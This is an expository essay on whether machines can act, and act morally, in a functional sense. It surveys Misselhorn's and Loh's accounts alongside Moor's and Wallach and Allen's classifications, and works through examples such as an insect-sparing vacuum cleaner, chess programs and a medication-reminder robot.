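# Functional agency for machines in German-language machine ethics

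## What is the dispute about machines as agents?

Machine ethics (*Maschinenethik* in German) draws on philosophy, computer science and robotics to study whether and how machines can make moral decisions, and whether they should. This sets it apart from older branches of the ethics of technology, which ask how people should handle a technology such as nuclear power. Some German-speaking philosophers hold that machines can act, and even act morally, in a limited functional sense that requires no consciousness or free will and brings no responsibility with it. The two main accounts of this view come from Catrin Misselhorn and Janina Loh. Several well-known German authors reject it and deny that a machine can think, want or decide anything.

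The dispute arises even over a household appliance such as a robot vacuum cleaner. Misselhorn (2018), in *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("basic questions of machine ethics"), starts with one that has a ladybird in its path and can suck it up, drive round it or chase it away. She then asks whether a spider should be treated differently. Nobody steers the robot, so it is autonomous in a minimal sense. She argues that the matter is a moral one because it depends on whether one may kill animals for the sake of cleaning.

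Misselhorn herself says that ordinary robot vacuum cleaners cannot make such a decision. But developers have worked on a version of the Roomba with an "ethics module" that takes the lives of insects into account, and the prototype has an optional kill button for spiders. Oliver Bendel, who works on information ethics and machine ethics in Switzerland, described an animal-friendly vacuum cleaner called LADYBIRD in a 2017 conference paper. If such a machine stops in front of the beetle, has it decided to spare the insect?

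One view is that the machine merely runs its program. A sensor sends a signal, the program maps it to a command, a motor stops, and only the developers decided anything. Another view is that the machine acts in a limited sense. It detects a morally relevant feature of its surroundings, such as a beetle, and behaves differently because of it, although it feels nothing for the beetle and nobody could blame it for crushing one. The boldest view is that the machine acts as people do, or that a more capable successor will, because human deciding is information processing too. Misselhorn calls her position a middle way. She argues that engineers can give machines a capacity for moral decision and action in a functional sense, but denies that this would reproduce consciousness, free will or self-reflection. She adds that working on an ethics for machines does not commit anyone to the view that humans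 are just moral machines.

People who think the vacuum cleaner merely runs often say that the programmer really decides. Misselhorn (2022) replies in *Artificial Moral Agents* that a chess program plays far better than the people who wrote it, so they cannot have given it the best move for each position. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best Go players in 2016, trained on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules and trained by playing against itself. Since the designers can neither foresee nor control every move, Misselhorn thinks it makes sense to call such a system an artificial agent.

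The argument from unpredictability works better for Go programs than for the ladybird vacuum cleaner. The builder of a vacuum cleaner with a kill button can predict fairly exactly what it will do when it meets a spider. Unpredictability alone is also poor evidence of agency, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. But the Go programs do show that "the programmer chose this move" can be plainly false, so anyone who wants to deny that machines act needs another reason.

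### Agents, patients, autonomy and intentionality

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons. A moral patient is anything that deserves moral consideration, whether or not it can act morally. Anyone who thinks that killing a ladybird needs a reason regards it as a moral patient, but nobody considers it a moral agent. Loh (2019), in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, observes that people generally recognise far fewer agents than patients. The number of patients depends on one's outlook. On an anthropocentric view only humans have intrinsic value, on a pathocentric view every being that can suffer has it, and on a biocentric view everything alive does.

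Robots might be moral patients without being agents. Loh cites the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who argues for robot rights because people who grant them are more likely to stay humane, much as Kant condemned cruelty to animals because it brutalises humans. One can accept that argument and still deny that robots act. Loh regards existing robots as candidates for moral patienthood but not moral agency, a more cautious view than a reader might expect from a defender of functional agency.

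Engineers and philosophers mean different things by "autonomy", which complicates the dispute. In the technical sense, a system is autonomous if it operates without direct outside control, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. In Kant's sense, an autonomous being gives itself the moral law and sets its own ends, whereas the vacuum cleaner only serves the ends of its makers and owners. Misselhorn concedes that artificial agents cannot be moral agents in the strict Kantian sense, because they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. The objection that machines lack Kantian autonomy therefore does not contradict her position.

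"Intentionality" is misleading in a similar way. In philosophy it means the property mental states have of being about something, not doing something on purpose. My belief that there is a beetle on the carpet, for example, is about the beetle. A state has merely derived intentionality if it is about something only because makers or users give it that meaning, as a red line on a map stands for a road because cartographers use it that way. Much of the dispute over machines concerns whether their internal states could ever have more than derived intentionality, and whether acting requires more.

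Loh also uses the distinction between strong and weak AI. The strong thesis is that engineers could in theory build robots that are intelligent, conscious and autonomous in the way humans are. The weak thesis is that they can only simulate such abilities. The distinction does not concern how powerful a system is, so a program that defeats every human at Go is compatible with either thesis. The case for functional agency needs only the weak thesis, so an argument against machine consciousness does not automatically count against that case.

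Extending a definition of Misselhorn's, Loh defines a robot as an electro-mechanical machine with some form of independent body, at least one processor, sensors that collect information about the world and effectors that turn signals into movement. It must also behave autonomously, or at least appear to, and be able to influence its environment. The vacuum cleaner meets this definition. Chatbots, ordinary computers and drones do not, strictly speaking, although Loh thinks these borderline cases deserve philosophical attention. Misselhorn's question was wider from the outset, since she counts software agents as well as robots with bodies among the possible artificial moral agents.

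### James Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The idea that agency comes in grades reached German machine ethics largely through two English-language schemes. James H. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed one in 2006 and restated it for general readers three years later in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. His scheme begins with *ethical impact agents*, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is an ethical impact agent if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Qatar's robotic camel jockeys are another example, because they reduce the need to exploit children as riders.

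*Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. Moor's examples are cockpit devices that warn pilots of a possible collision with the ground or another aircraft, and the cash machine, which checks the customer's funds and often limits daily withdrawals. He calls this a built-in virtue. There are also built-in vices, such as that of a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam. Misselhorn adds the example of a slot machine designed to get people to spend as much time and money on it as possible.

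*Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what should be done, even when principles conflict. In 2009 Moor thought such machines existed only in fiction, and he illustrated the category with Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. *Full ethical agents* also make ethical judgements, but they have the metaphysical features that we usually attribute to ourselves as well, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. The prime example is a normal adult human. Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for research because they are sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

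Moor separates automatic reactions to given situations from general principles that an agent adjusts or interprets to fit new ones. If the beetle-sparing vacuum cleaner's module only stops the motor whenever a camera detects an insect, the machine is an implicit agent, like a cash machine. To be an explicit agent, it would have to represent the animal's life as something that matters and weigh it against other things that matter, such as an owner's allergy, in cases that its designers had not listed. The border between the two is not entirely sharp, because "spare insects unless someone has pressed the button" is also a general rule of a kind.

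Moor describes explicit agents as "acting *from* ethics, not merely *according* to ethics". The phrase recalls Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely conforming to it. Misselhorn reads this more modestly, placing explicit agents somewhere between Kant's moral subject, who acts from duty, and his prudent merchant, whose self-interest only happens to coincide with duty. She takes Moor to mean that such a system can discern and process the morally relevant aspects of a situation as such and react in ways that fit various situations. Moor himself went further at times and hoped that a machine might one day *understand* ethics.

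Moor uses chess to argue that consciousness is not necessary for ethics. A chess computer has no consciousness but plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he sees no reason why ethics should be different. He makes a similar argument about free will. Humans are commonly thought to need moral freedom to overcome temptation and self-interest, but engineers might build robots that resist both from the start. He thinks the most serious objection is practical, because ethics depends heavily on common-sense knowledge and the computers of the time had little of it.

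I find the chess comparison only half convincing as Moor uses it, and the reason matters for everything that follows.

The quality of play in chess can be judged from the position on the board alone. In many moral theories, above all Kant's, the agent's reasons also matter. The comparison with chess therefore supports the claim that an unconscious machine could reach good moral decisions, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the machine would act for ethical reasons.

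Misselhorn raises a different objection, to the two lower categories, impact agents and implicit agents. She doubts that a digital watch or a cash machine deserves to be called an agent, because the watch's moral quality lies solely in how people use it and the cash machine's is entirely due to its designers. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* applies the name very broadly, classing a knife as an impact agent and the blunt plastic knife from an airline meal as an implicit one, though nobody supposes that a plastic knife does anything. Wendell Wallach, one of the early writers on machine morality, nevertheless calls the terms well entrenched in conversations about AI, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether the four categories still have regulatory value given the European Union's AI Act.

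### Wallach and Allen's two scales

Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen set out the other scheme in *Moral Machines* (2009), which they wrote with engineers in mind. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the book discusses whether the world needs artificial moral agents and whether people want computers to make moral decisions, but it spends most of its length on how to design such agents. A scheme of degrees suits that purpose. Wallach and Allen use two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity, instead of four levels, and a device can rank high on one scale and low on the other.

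| Device | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | none | none | no moral capacity |
| Child safety lock | none | some, all of it from the design | operational morality |
| Autopilot | high | little or none | functional according to Misselhorn, operational according to Loh |
| MedEthEx, a medical ethics program | very low or none | high | functional morality |
| Adult human | full | full | full moral agency |

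Wallach and Allen use the term "operational morality", and avoid the word "agency", when the morality of a tool remains within the control of its designers and users. For example, whether a hammer drives in a nail or breaks a skull depends wholly on the person holding it, and a child safety lock embodies its designer's concern for children. Functional morality begins where machines themselves have "the capacity for assessing and responding to moral challenges". Humans have full moral agency.

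Yale Scientific explains the scales with a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. But there is nothing ethical about sensitivity to temperature. The second scale applies only if the inputs matter morally and the system handles them accordingly.

The two German accounts disagree about the autopilot. Loh lists it as an operational agent and says that very few robots have reached the functional level so far, giving MedEthEx as the example. Misselhorn puts both under functional morality, the autopilot for its autonomy and MedEthEx for its sensitivity. On her classification, functional morality can include a system with hardly any grasp of moral matters, or a teaching program that does not act in the world. Misselhorn therefore concludes that functional morality does not necessarily involve agency, and that one has to specify separately what makes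 a system a functional moral *agent*. She defines such an agent as a system that recognises morally relevant information, processes it and acts on it. An autopilot that ignores moral considerations does not meet this definition, even though she grants it functional morality in Wallach and Allen's sense.

Allen (2010) wanted to keep the adjective "artificial". In an interview for the Austrian publication *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, he warned that without it people risk "losing sight of our own role in shaping these systems".

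### Graded action in German sociology

German scholars had a graded concept of action well before machine ethics became a topic there, though it came from sociologists and was not about morality. In 2002 Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer took on a formula that, in their view, summed up the traditional separation of humans and technology: "Menschen handeln, Maschinen funktionieren nur" (humans act, machines only function). Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln*, question both halves. People spend much of their time following routines and prescribed programs, and newer technology does more than execute fixed sequences. They propose three levels of action:

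- **Causality.** To act is to bring about a change. At this level it makes no difference whether a bank clerk or a cash machine counts out the notes.
- **Contingency.** To act is also to be able to do otherwise. A clerk can respond when a customer suddenly wants a smaller sum in small notes, while the cash machine of the time carried on with its program. Adaptive software agents reach this level to some degree.
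- **Intentionality.** People, or the system itself, use a vocabulary of beliefs, aims and intentions to interpret or steer the behaviour.

The last level is the contentious one. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer admit that, on the usual understanding, a chess program cannot have the will to win, but they note that people can still interpret it as if an intention drove all its operations in one direction. They also point to software agents whose programmers specify beliefs, desires and intentions in the design, so these terms help to organise what the program does as well as helping observers interpret it.

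They combine this with the idea that action is spread over many parties. For example, the pilot flies tourists to Tenerife, but so does the airline, and perhaps the autopilot during the landing. After a crash, investigators and courts use the flight recorder to establish what the pilot did and what the software did, and they assign responsibility more finely than a choice between human and technical failure would allow.

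A sceptic will object that all this only describes how people talk about machines. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer largely accept that description, but reply that people also ascribe intentions to one another from outward signs, so ascription alone cannot distinguish human action from the technical kind. Whether machines act then becomes an empirical question about which technologies people treat as acting, in which settings and with what consequences. Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert returned to this position in *Technik, Handeln und Praxis* (2019). The position is coherent, but it deliberately gives little weight to what a machine would need to have inside it in order to act. It also offers no account of moral reasons, so it doesn't settle whether the vacuum cleaner spares the ladybird *for a reason*.

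### The German-language debate since 2018

Philosophers took up that question in earnest at the end of the 2010s. Misselhorn published *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* with Reclam in 2018, for the disciplines involved and for a wider public. Bendel edited the *Handbuch Maschinenethik*, a reference work whose chapters appeared online from 2018, and Misselhorn contributed to it. Loh's *Roboterethik* followed in 2019. Loh takes robot ethics to cover robots as possible moral agents, as moral patients and as parts of relations with humans. The field was still small. Loh wrote in the same year that academic philosophy in the German-speaking countries did not yet generally recognise it as a discipline, whereas English-language authors had produced a canon of classic texts since the middle of the twentieth century.

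The public was more likely to hear the opposite view, which philosophers such as Markus Gabriel, Julian Nida-Rümelin and Richard David Precht presented in popular books and in the Feuilleton, the culture and ideas pages of German-language newspapers. They denied that machines have any thoughts or wants of their own. In its most sweeping form, this view holds that machines cannot in principle think, want, decide or act in any sense.

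## When does a machine act, according to Catrin Misselhorn?

Misselhorn begins her account of machine agency with the everyday distinction between what something does and what merely happens to it. A goalkeeper who dives for a ball has done something, whereas a person who slips on ice has not. Misselhorn then asks which capacities something needs in order to act. Her answer has to cover a range from simple purposeful behaviour, such as a spider walking across a table, to human actions that involve self-consciousness and free will.

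Misselhorn's minimum condition for agency is interactivity, which means that an agent and its environment can act upon each other. She takes this condition from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's 2004 work on the morality of artificial agents, but she does not think it is enough. A boulder in a stream meets it, since the water wears down the boulder and the boulder diverts the water. An agent's interactions with its environment must also show some autonomy and some intelligence, both of which Misselhorn treats as matters of degree.

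### Autonomy and intelligence

Misselhorn uses "autonomy" in the technical sense, and a system is more autonomous if it can adapt, change how it operates or learn. Floridi and Sanders treat adaptivity as a separate condition, whereas Misselhorn regards it as a higher degree of autonomy, though she suspects that the difference is only terminological.

Misselhorn (2018), in *Maschinenethik und „Artificial Morality“*, describes the same dimension as *Selbstursprünglichkeit*, roughly the capacity to be the origin of what one does. Some philosophers have taken this to mean starting an action without any prior cause. She thinks nobody has to accept this demanding and disputed idea. A machine has a simple form of the capacity if it interacts with its environment, adapts to changing conditions and can start an activity without direct human intervention.

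Intelligence, the other dimension, is the ability to reason within some domain. In the 2018 article she calls it the ability to be guided by reasons. It also matters how a system gets its results, which Misselhorn illustrates in *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* with noughts and crosses. A programmer can quite easily have a computer generate all 255,168 possible games and mark the winning ones, after which the program only has to read its best move off a list. She thinks most people would not call that intelligent, but would be more willing to use the word if a program worked out the rules by watching games, found the right answer to a position new to it, or could learn other board games as well.

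Wallach and Allen's scales were autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Misselhorn's second dimension is more general than ethical sensitivity, so she can call something an agent without calling it a moral agent.

Misselhorn includes animals, groups, humans and some artificial systems in her scheme but does not give them exact positions, so placing them is partly a matter of judgement. A spider has a good deal of autonomy: nobody operates it, it starts moving by itself, and it adjusts to a broken thread or a gust of wind. Its intelligence covers little beyond webs, prey and mates. A chess program reasons better than any human in its one domain but has little autonomy. Somebody has to start the game, and unless the program can learn, it doesn't change how it plays with experience. Humans rank high on both autonomy and intelligence, and they can reason about almost anything.

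A group agent is a body, such as a company or a court, that makes decisions collectively. If a board votes to close a factory, the company closes it, even though several directors may have voted against. No outsider needs to steer the company, and it can draw on what all its members know, so it ranks fairly high on both dimensions. Misselhorn notes that one can describe the beliefs and aims of groups, like those of machines, by the role they play, and refers to Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency. Anyone who accepts that a company acts accepts that an agent need not have a brain of its own. Since a company acts only through what its members do, the fact that a machine's behaviour depends on people does not by itself show that the machine does nothing.

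Misselhorn distinguishes goal-directed agents, intentional agents, agents with higher-order intentionality (who have beliefs about beliefs, for instance) and persons. Two dimensions, technical autonomy and skill in reasoning, put agents in a rough order, but the human case shows a limit of the scheme, because consciousness is not simply a large amount of either. A chess program could become far more adaptive and far cleverer without getting any nearer to feeling something. A machine could rank high on both dimensions without becoming a full moral agent, and Misselhorn lists separately the capacities it would still lack.

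### How a chess program acts

Misselhorn's standard example of a machine that acts is a chess program. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2022) describes how the program picks out the information relevant to chess, beginning with the current position of the pieces, and determines which moves the rules permit. It then calculates which of these moves is most promising, with the objective of winning the game.

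Misselhorn does not describe the calculation, but a classic chess program works roughly like this. Suppose the program can either take a pawn or retreat a bishop. If it takes the pawn, the opponent has two replies, and the program scores the resulting positions at +3 and −5 from its own side. If it retreats the bishop, the scores after the two replies are +1 and 0. The program rates each move by its lower score, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Taking the pawn therefore rates −5 and retreating the bishop rates 0, so the program retreats the bishop. Real programs look much further ahead and evaluate far more positions.

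The programmers of a game-playing program write a scoring rule that gives high scores to positions from which players tend to win, and a procedure that favours positions with high scores. None of the code contains a wish to win. Misselhorn calls the program's behaviour goal-directed and intelligent because its actions are suited to reaching its objective. The objective comes from outside, and the program cannot choose to lose today to encourage a beginner, but it does find the means to reach the objective. When the opponent blocks one attack, the program searches for another, often in positions that nobody has seen before.

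She adds that playing against a chess program would lose its point if one did not ascribe certain qualities of an agent to it. This has some merit, because a player who wonders what the program is trying to do with its knight is looking for a purpose, which nobody does with a tennis ball machine. But the argument only concerns how players think, which brings her close to the sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, who asked only which technologies people treat as acting.

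The program is not a moral agent, because it does not register anything morally relevant. If its opponent is a seven-year-old who starts to cry, the best move stays the same because the position on the board has not changed.

Misselhorn's remarks on intelligence are not quite consistent. If behaviour is intelligent whenever it suits an objective, the noughts-and-crosses program with its list is perfectly intelligent, since it need never lose. Yet according to the book, the program is not intelligent, because it only looks things up. This stricter standard suits her case better. A chess program has to work out positions that no one has listed for it, which is a reason to take it more seriously as an agent than a machine that consults a table.

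### Do the programmers decide?

Misselhorn answers the objection that the programmers really decide by arguing that they can neither foresee nor control individual moves. She has used this reply since 2018 but has given it varying weight. In her 2022 handbook chapter, *Artificial Moral Agents*, she says that the term "artificial agent" makes sense *because* humans cannot predict or control such systems. In the essay of the same year, she first says that the program's behaviour is goal-directed and intelligent, and then adds that humans cannot predict or control it.

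Thunderstorms and roulette wheels are unpredictable, but that doesn't make them agents. An agent can also be predictable. A man who has ordered the same soup every Friday for twenty years is still acting when he orders it. How predictable a program is also depends on who is trying to predict it. If the program makes no random choices, an engineer can run an exact copy on a faster computer and see every move before the original plays it. It would be odd if running the copy stopped the original from being an agent.

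Misselhorn concedes that her reply is "an epistemic point", meaning one about what people can know, since the software fixes what the program does whether or not anyone can foresee it. But she argues that the same would be true of humans in a deterministic world. Even if the laws of nature fixed everything people do, nobody could predict or control their behaviour, at least as things stand today, and determinism is no reason to deny that humans are agents. Indeterminism would not help, because it only adds chance, which seems to be as much of a problem for agency as determinism is.

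This is a good answer to the view that nothing with a fixed outcome can be an action, but a weaker one to the original objection that *other people* fixed the outcome. The programmers wrote the scoring rule to make the machine win, whereas nobody wrote the laws of nature to get a commuter onto the 8.15 train.

Misselhorn's idea of autonomy offers a better reply, as Loh explains it in the article *Roboterethik* (not Loh's book of the same title). On this reading, an autonomous agent's actions are determined by internal factors over which the agent has some control. Whether it came by its reasons through upbringing or programming is secondary. Children also get aims from their parents, and they still act. Loh adds that, with a little exaggeration, one could call programming a hard form of upbringing and upbringing a very soft form of programming.

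The parallel makes machines seem more independent than they are. Grown children can reject what their parents taught them, but Misselhorn says that artificial systems cannot reflect on the values behind their moral decisions, justify them or change them independently. She takes this as a reason why machines cannot bear moral responsibility. They may still act, but "control" by the agent can then mean only that the system's own processing selects the move.

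In her reply to the objection, Misselhorn says in her 2018 article that developers can foresee less and less of what a system will decide as AI advances. This is in tension with her later discussion of a self-driving car that must endanger either its passengers or children on the road, where she says that a human could decide on the spot, while designers have settled an autonomous system's behaviour in advance. One can reconcile the two statements by distinguishing a rule from its application. An officer who orders a sentry to stop every vehicle without a permit has decided on a policy, but the sentry still decides to stop a particular lorry that the officer knows nothing about.

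Bendel accepts this double use of the word. In the same issue, he writes that a self-driving car that carries straight on in an accident has also made a decision, one that its developer gave it. He knows that some people refuse to speak of machines deciding, but thinks this makes it difficult to talk about machines. In a certain sense, he says, robots do not play football either.

Unpredictability alone does not show that a program decides. A chess programmer cannot predict each move, but a minister who sets a pension formula also cannot say what a particular retired bus driver will receive, and nobody thinks the formula decides. I think the difference is that the chess program compares alternatives and selects the one that best serves an end, while the pension formula pursues no end and yields the same amount whether or not the bus driver can pay the rent.

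Misselhorn's argument therefore depends mainly on goal-directedness. She uses unpredictability only to refute the claim that the programmer chose this particular move.

Goal-directedness is not enough for agency either. A river flows around obstacles to the sea, so in a loose sense it reaches the same end by different routes. Misselhorn's account excludes it because she requires information processing, and a river doesn't register the obstacles or compare the routes. A thermostat is a harder case. It registers the temperature and switches on the heating until the room is warm, but it has only one way of getting there. On a graded view, one can say that the thermostat has a tiny amount of agency or that the scale starts a little higher up, and Misselhorn does not name a threshold. This need not defeat her account, since nobody can say exactly when a hill becomes a mountain either. But saying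 that machines can act is not very informative without saying how much agency is meant.

Misselhorn's emphasis on goals also allows a machine to act by foreseeable means. In *Roboterethik*, a paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Misselhorn (2019) says that the same lack of control and predictability lies behind the most important ethical objections to machine ethics. For this reason, she warns in the handbook chapter against relying blindly on artificial moral agents. She also wants to confine systems that learn their morality from the bottom up to the laboratory, partly because people find them hard to predict and explain. If unpredictability made a machine an agent, making a moral machine safer in this respect would make it less of an agent.

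### What a moral agent has to add

According to Misselhorn, a moral agent, unlike the chess program, must act on moral reasons. A reason combines something that works like a belief with something that works like a desire. Misselhorn gives the example of a system that has patient autonomy as one of its values. If the system concludes that a situation violates the patient's autonomy, it will try to influence the situation to restore that autonomy.

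A care system can follow steps similar to those in chess. If it registers that its user has not taken her tablets, it can remind her again, wait, or tell her family, and it has to weigh her health against her right to decide for herself. The rules of chess define winning, but somebody has to tell the care system how much a wish to be left alone should count, or at least give it a way to find out.

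Misselhorn places explicit moral agents between Kant's prudent merchant and someone who acts from duty. The merchant charges everyone the same price, even a child, because honest dealing is good for business, whereas someone acting from duty would charge the child a fair price because it is the right thing to do.

A robot vacuum cleaner might avoid ladybirds because they clog its filter. It would then spare them much as the merchant spares the child, and with a better filter it would suck them up. Another might classify a ladybird as an animal, apply a rule against killing animals just to clean a carpet, and avoid it even with a better filter. Only the second machine processes the morally relevant aspects of the situation *as such*, which Misselhorn requires of an explicit moral agent. She also requires the agent's behaviour to result from applying the relevant moral norm.

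The beetle-sparing machine still does not act from duty, since it has no will. Misselhorn adds that free will would allow an agent to recognise the moral option and decide against it. Artificial systems cannot do this so far, so the machine can do wrong only by mistake, for example by taking a beetle for a crumb. She thinks that artificial systems should not have this ability, to protect their users.

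For this reason, the word "between" is slightly misleading. The machine is closer to duty than the merchant is in what guides its behaviour. But the merchant has a will and might one day give the child a fair price simply because it is fair, which the machine could not do.

In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Dr. Catrin Misselhorn*, Misselhorn also makes a more modest comparison. She likens functional morality in some respects to the conventional stage in psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scheme of moral development, at which people go by the norms and expectations of those around them. The machine's moral standards come from its programmers, not from its own deliberation, and apply only in certain areas, whereas human morality can extend to any moral issue. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the machine's abilities, because a person at the conventional stage may develop beyond it.

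I find "as such" the hardest part of her condition to pin down. The beetle-sparing machine's programmers have attached a high value to the category "animal". If they had attached it to dust instead, the machine would protect dust just as carefully, using the same pattern of processing. The category is moral because the people who build and use the machine understand it that way. A critic could say that the machine merely follows a rule whose subject happens to be moral, and that this falls short of acting on a moral reason. Misselhorn can answer that a functional agent need not understand why beetles matter, just as a chess program need not understand why anyone would want to win. How good that answer is depends on what the machine has in place of beliefs and desires.

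## What are quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires?

On the standard theory of action, which goes back to David Hume, a reason for doing something consists of a belief and a desire. Misselhorn gives the example of going to the library because one wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes that the library has it. Both are needed. Someone who wants to read the novel but thinks the library has lent it out won't go, and neither will someone who knows it is on the shelf but doesn't want to read it.

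Philosophers often replace "desire" with the wider term "pro-attitude", which covers any attitude that something ought to happen that has not happened yet. Moral reasons then have the same structure as other reasons. A utilitarian who gives money to a charity judges that it is good to maximise pleasure, which is a pro-attitude, and believes that this donation will produce the best balance of pleasure over pain. Some versions of the theory add an intention to settle which desire takes effect, because people have many desires that they never act on. Misselhorn leaves this complication aside.

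The theory poses a problem for her claim that a machine can act on moral reasons. If reasons consist of mental states and machines have none, machines never act for a reason. Some philosophers deny that machines have beliefs and desires because they think machines lack intentionality, meaning that nothing inside a machine is about anything. Misselhorn answers that a machine can have states that function like beliefs and desires without being beliefs and desires in the full sense. She calls these quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

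### Davidson's demand for language and Dennett's stance

Misselhorn starts from the most demanding view, Donald Davidson's, which holds that intentionality requires complex linguistic abilities and that only humans have them. On this view, a dog that barks up a tree does not believe that there is a cat in it. When Davidson published the argument in 1982, no machine could hold much of a conversation, so his requirement excluded machines as well as dogs. Excluding machines on that ground would be harder today.

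Other philosophers, such as Fred Dretske, allow that animals have beliefs and desires even though they cannot speak. To Misselhorn, this seems to bring intentional agency within reach of artificial systems too. She acknowledges that Dretske himself doubted that machines could be genuinely intelligent without the right kind of history. A dog has learned from experience what the rattle of its lead means, whereas a robot's sensor triggers its motor only because an engineer connected them.

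Machines can count as having beliefs and desires far more easily on the view that philosophers often ascribe to Daniel Dennett. On this view, attributing beliefs and desires to something is a strategy for explaining and predicting its behaviour, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. Anything whose behaviour people can best predict this way is an intentional system, whatever goes on inside it. One could in principle explain a chess program in purely physical terms, but it is much quicker to assume that it wants to win. Dennett concluded that "some computers undeniably are intentional systems", but he left open whether any computer can be conscious or have thoughts.

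Misselhorn objects that Dennett makes it too easy for machines to be moral agents. The reason she gives is that he treats the machine as a black box, so his view offers little inspiration to anyone who wants to build one. That is a fair complaint from someone who has worked on the design of care systems, but it doesn't show that Dennett is wrong about what agency is, since an account of agency can be correct without being useful to engineers.

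*Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* contains a better reason, although Misselhorn does not direct it at Dennett. She points out that it would be absurd to call a pocket calculator more intelligent than most people because it calculates faster and makes fewer mistakes. As in her noughts-and-crosses example, it matters how a system solves a problem. Suppose two care systems behave identically, but one works out what to do while the other plays back a recording that happens to fit every time. The intentional stance works equally well for predicting both, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

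Some philosophers of machine morality think moral agency should not depend on inner states. *Do others mind?*, for instance, criticises accounts that grant moral agency only to entities with internal mental states. Misselhorn does not require a machine to have mental states in the full sense, but she does want something inside it to play their role.

### The machine table of a reminder robot

A machine's state is functionally equivalent to a belief if its function for the machine is analogous to the belief's function for a human. It doesn't matter what the state consists of, just as a mechanical pump can do the work of a heart without being made of muscle. But theories of mind differ over which functions count, and Misselhorn goes through several kinds of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do.

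Machine functionalism is the simplest version of functionalism. It equates the mind with a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that Alan Turing developed around 1936. The machine reads symbols from a tape, processes them by fixed rules and writes the results back. The rules are listed in a machine table. For each combination of state and input, the table gives the output the machine produces and the state it enters next.

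Misselhorn gives the general form of such a table but no example, so the example below is not hers. She does ask how often and how obtrusively a care system should remind somebody to take medicine. In the example, a robot reminds an elderly woman, Frau Vogel, to take her morning tablets. It has a clock, a sensor in the lid of her pillbox, a loudspeaker and a lamp. Frau Vogel can set a switch to "health first" or "peace first". Each cell of the table gives the robot's output and then its next state.

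| State | The clock reaches eight | Half an hour passes | The lid opens | Frau Vogel moves the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (tablets due, health first) | nothing; S1 | speaks; S1 | nothing; S3 | nothing; S2 |
| S2 (tablets due, peace first) | nothing; S2 | flashes lamp; S2 | nothing; S4 | nothing; S1 |
| S3 (tablets taken, health first) | nothing; S1 | nothing; S3 | nothing; S3 | nothing; S4 |
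| S4 (tablets taken, peace first) | nothing; S2 | nothing; S4 | nothing; S4 | nothing; S3 |

Overnight the robot is in S3. At eight it goes into S1, and at half past eight it reminds Frau Vogel aloud. She finds this annoying and moves the switch, which puts the robot into S2, so at nine it only flashes its lamp. When she opens the pillbox, it goes into S4 and does nothing more until the next morning.

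The feature shared by S1 and S2 functions as a belief that the tablets are due. The clock triggers it, opening the lid ends it, and the robot gives reminders only while it lasts. Like a belief, it can be wrong. If Frau Vogel opens the box to show her grandson the tablets and then forgets to take any, the robot stops reminding her even though the tablets are still due.

The setting "health first", which S1 and S3 share, functions as a desire. It determines what the robot does if she hasn't taken the tablets, but doesn't record whether she has. As in the library example, neither part is enough alone. In S3 the robot has the desire-like part without the belief-like one and says nothing, while in S2 it has the belief-like part but only flashes its lamp.

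However, the table contains only four states, and the words in brackets are there to help the reader. Simple machine functionalism treats mental states as unstructured, so nothing about "S1" separates a belief from a desire. An engineer could build the robot with four unconnected states, or with one memory cell for the tablets and another for the setting. Frau Vogel would never notice the difference, but only the second robot would contain one thing that functions as the belief and another that functions as the desire.

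The representational theory of mind requires structure of this kind. On this theory, a thought consists of parts that can recur in other thoughts, which explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Jerry Fodor, its best-known proponent, combined it with the computational view. He regarded thinking as computation over symbols that are structured like the expressions of a natural language and form a "language of thought". The robot with two memory cells has a little of this structure, but it could not represent that the neighbour's tablets are due, because it has no symbol for the neighbour.

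Two further kinds of functionalism differ in how they determine the role of a belief. Analytic functionalism takes it from folk psychology, the common-sense view of how thoughts, wishes and behaviour are connected. On this view, a person who thinks your tablets are due and cares about your health is likely to remind you. The robot fits that pattern, but not others that are just as familiar. A caring person would stop reminding you on hearing that the doctor had cancelled the prescription, and would worry if you didn't answer.

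Psycho-functionalism instead uses scientific psychology to define the role, and may describe it at the level of neurons. By that standard, Frau Vogel's robot has nothing like a belief, since nothing in its two memory cells resembles what happens in a brain. Whether the robot has the functional equivalent of a belief therefore depends on the version of functionalism used.

### Searle's Chinese Room and Walton's quasi-emotions

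Functionalists hold that a state which plays the right role is a mental state. John Searle argued that running a program, at least, is not enough for having a mind. In his thought experiment, he sits in a room and carries out a computer program by hand. People outside push Chinese symbols under the door, and he looks up which symbols to send back in a manual that doesn't explain what any of them mean. His answers make sense to the Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that rules for handling symbols do not give the symbols meaning, so a computer that only follows such rules will never have genuine understanding.

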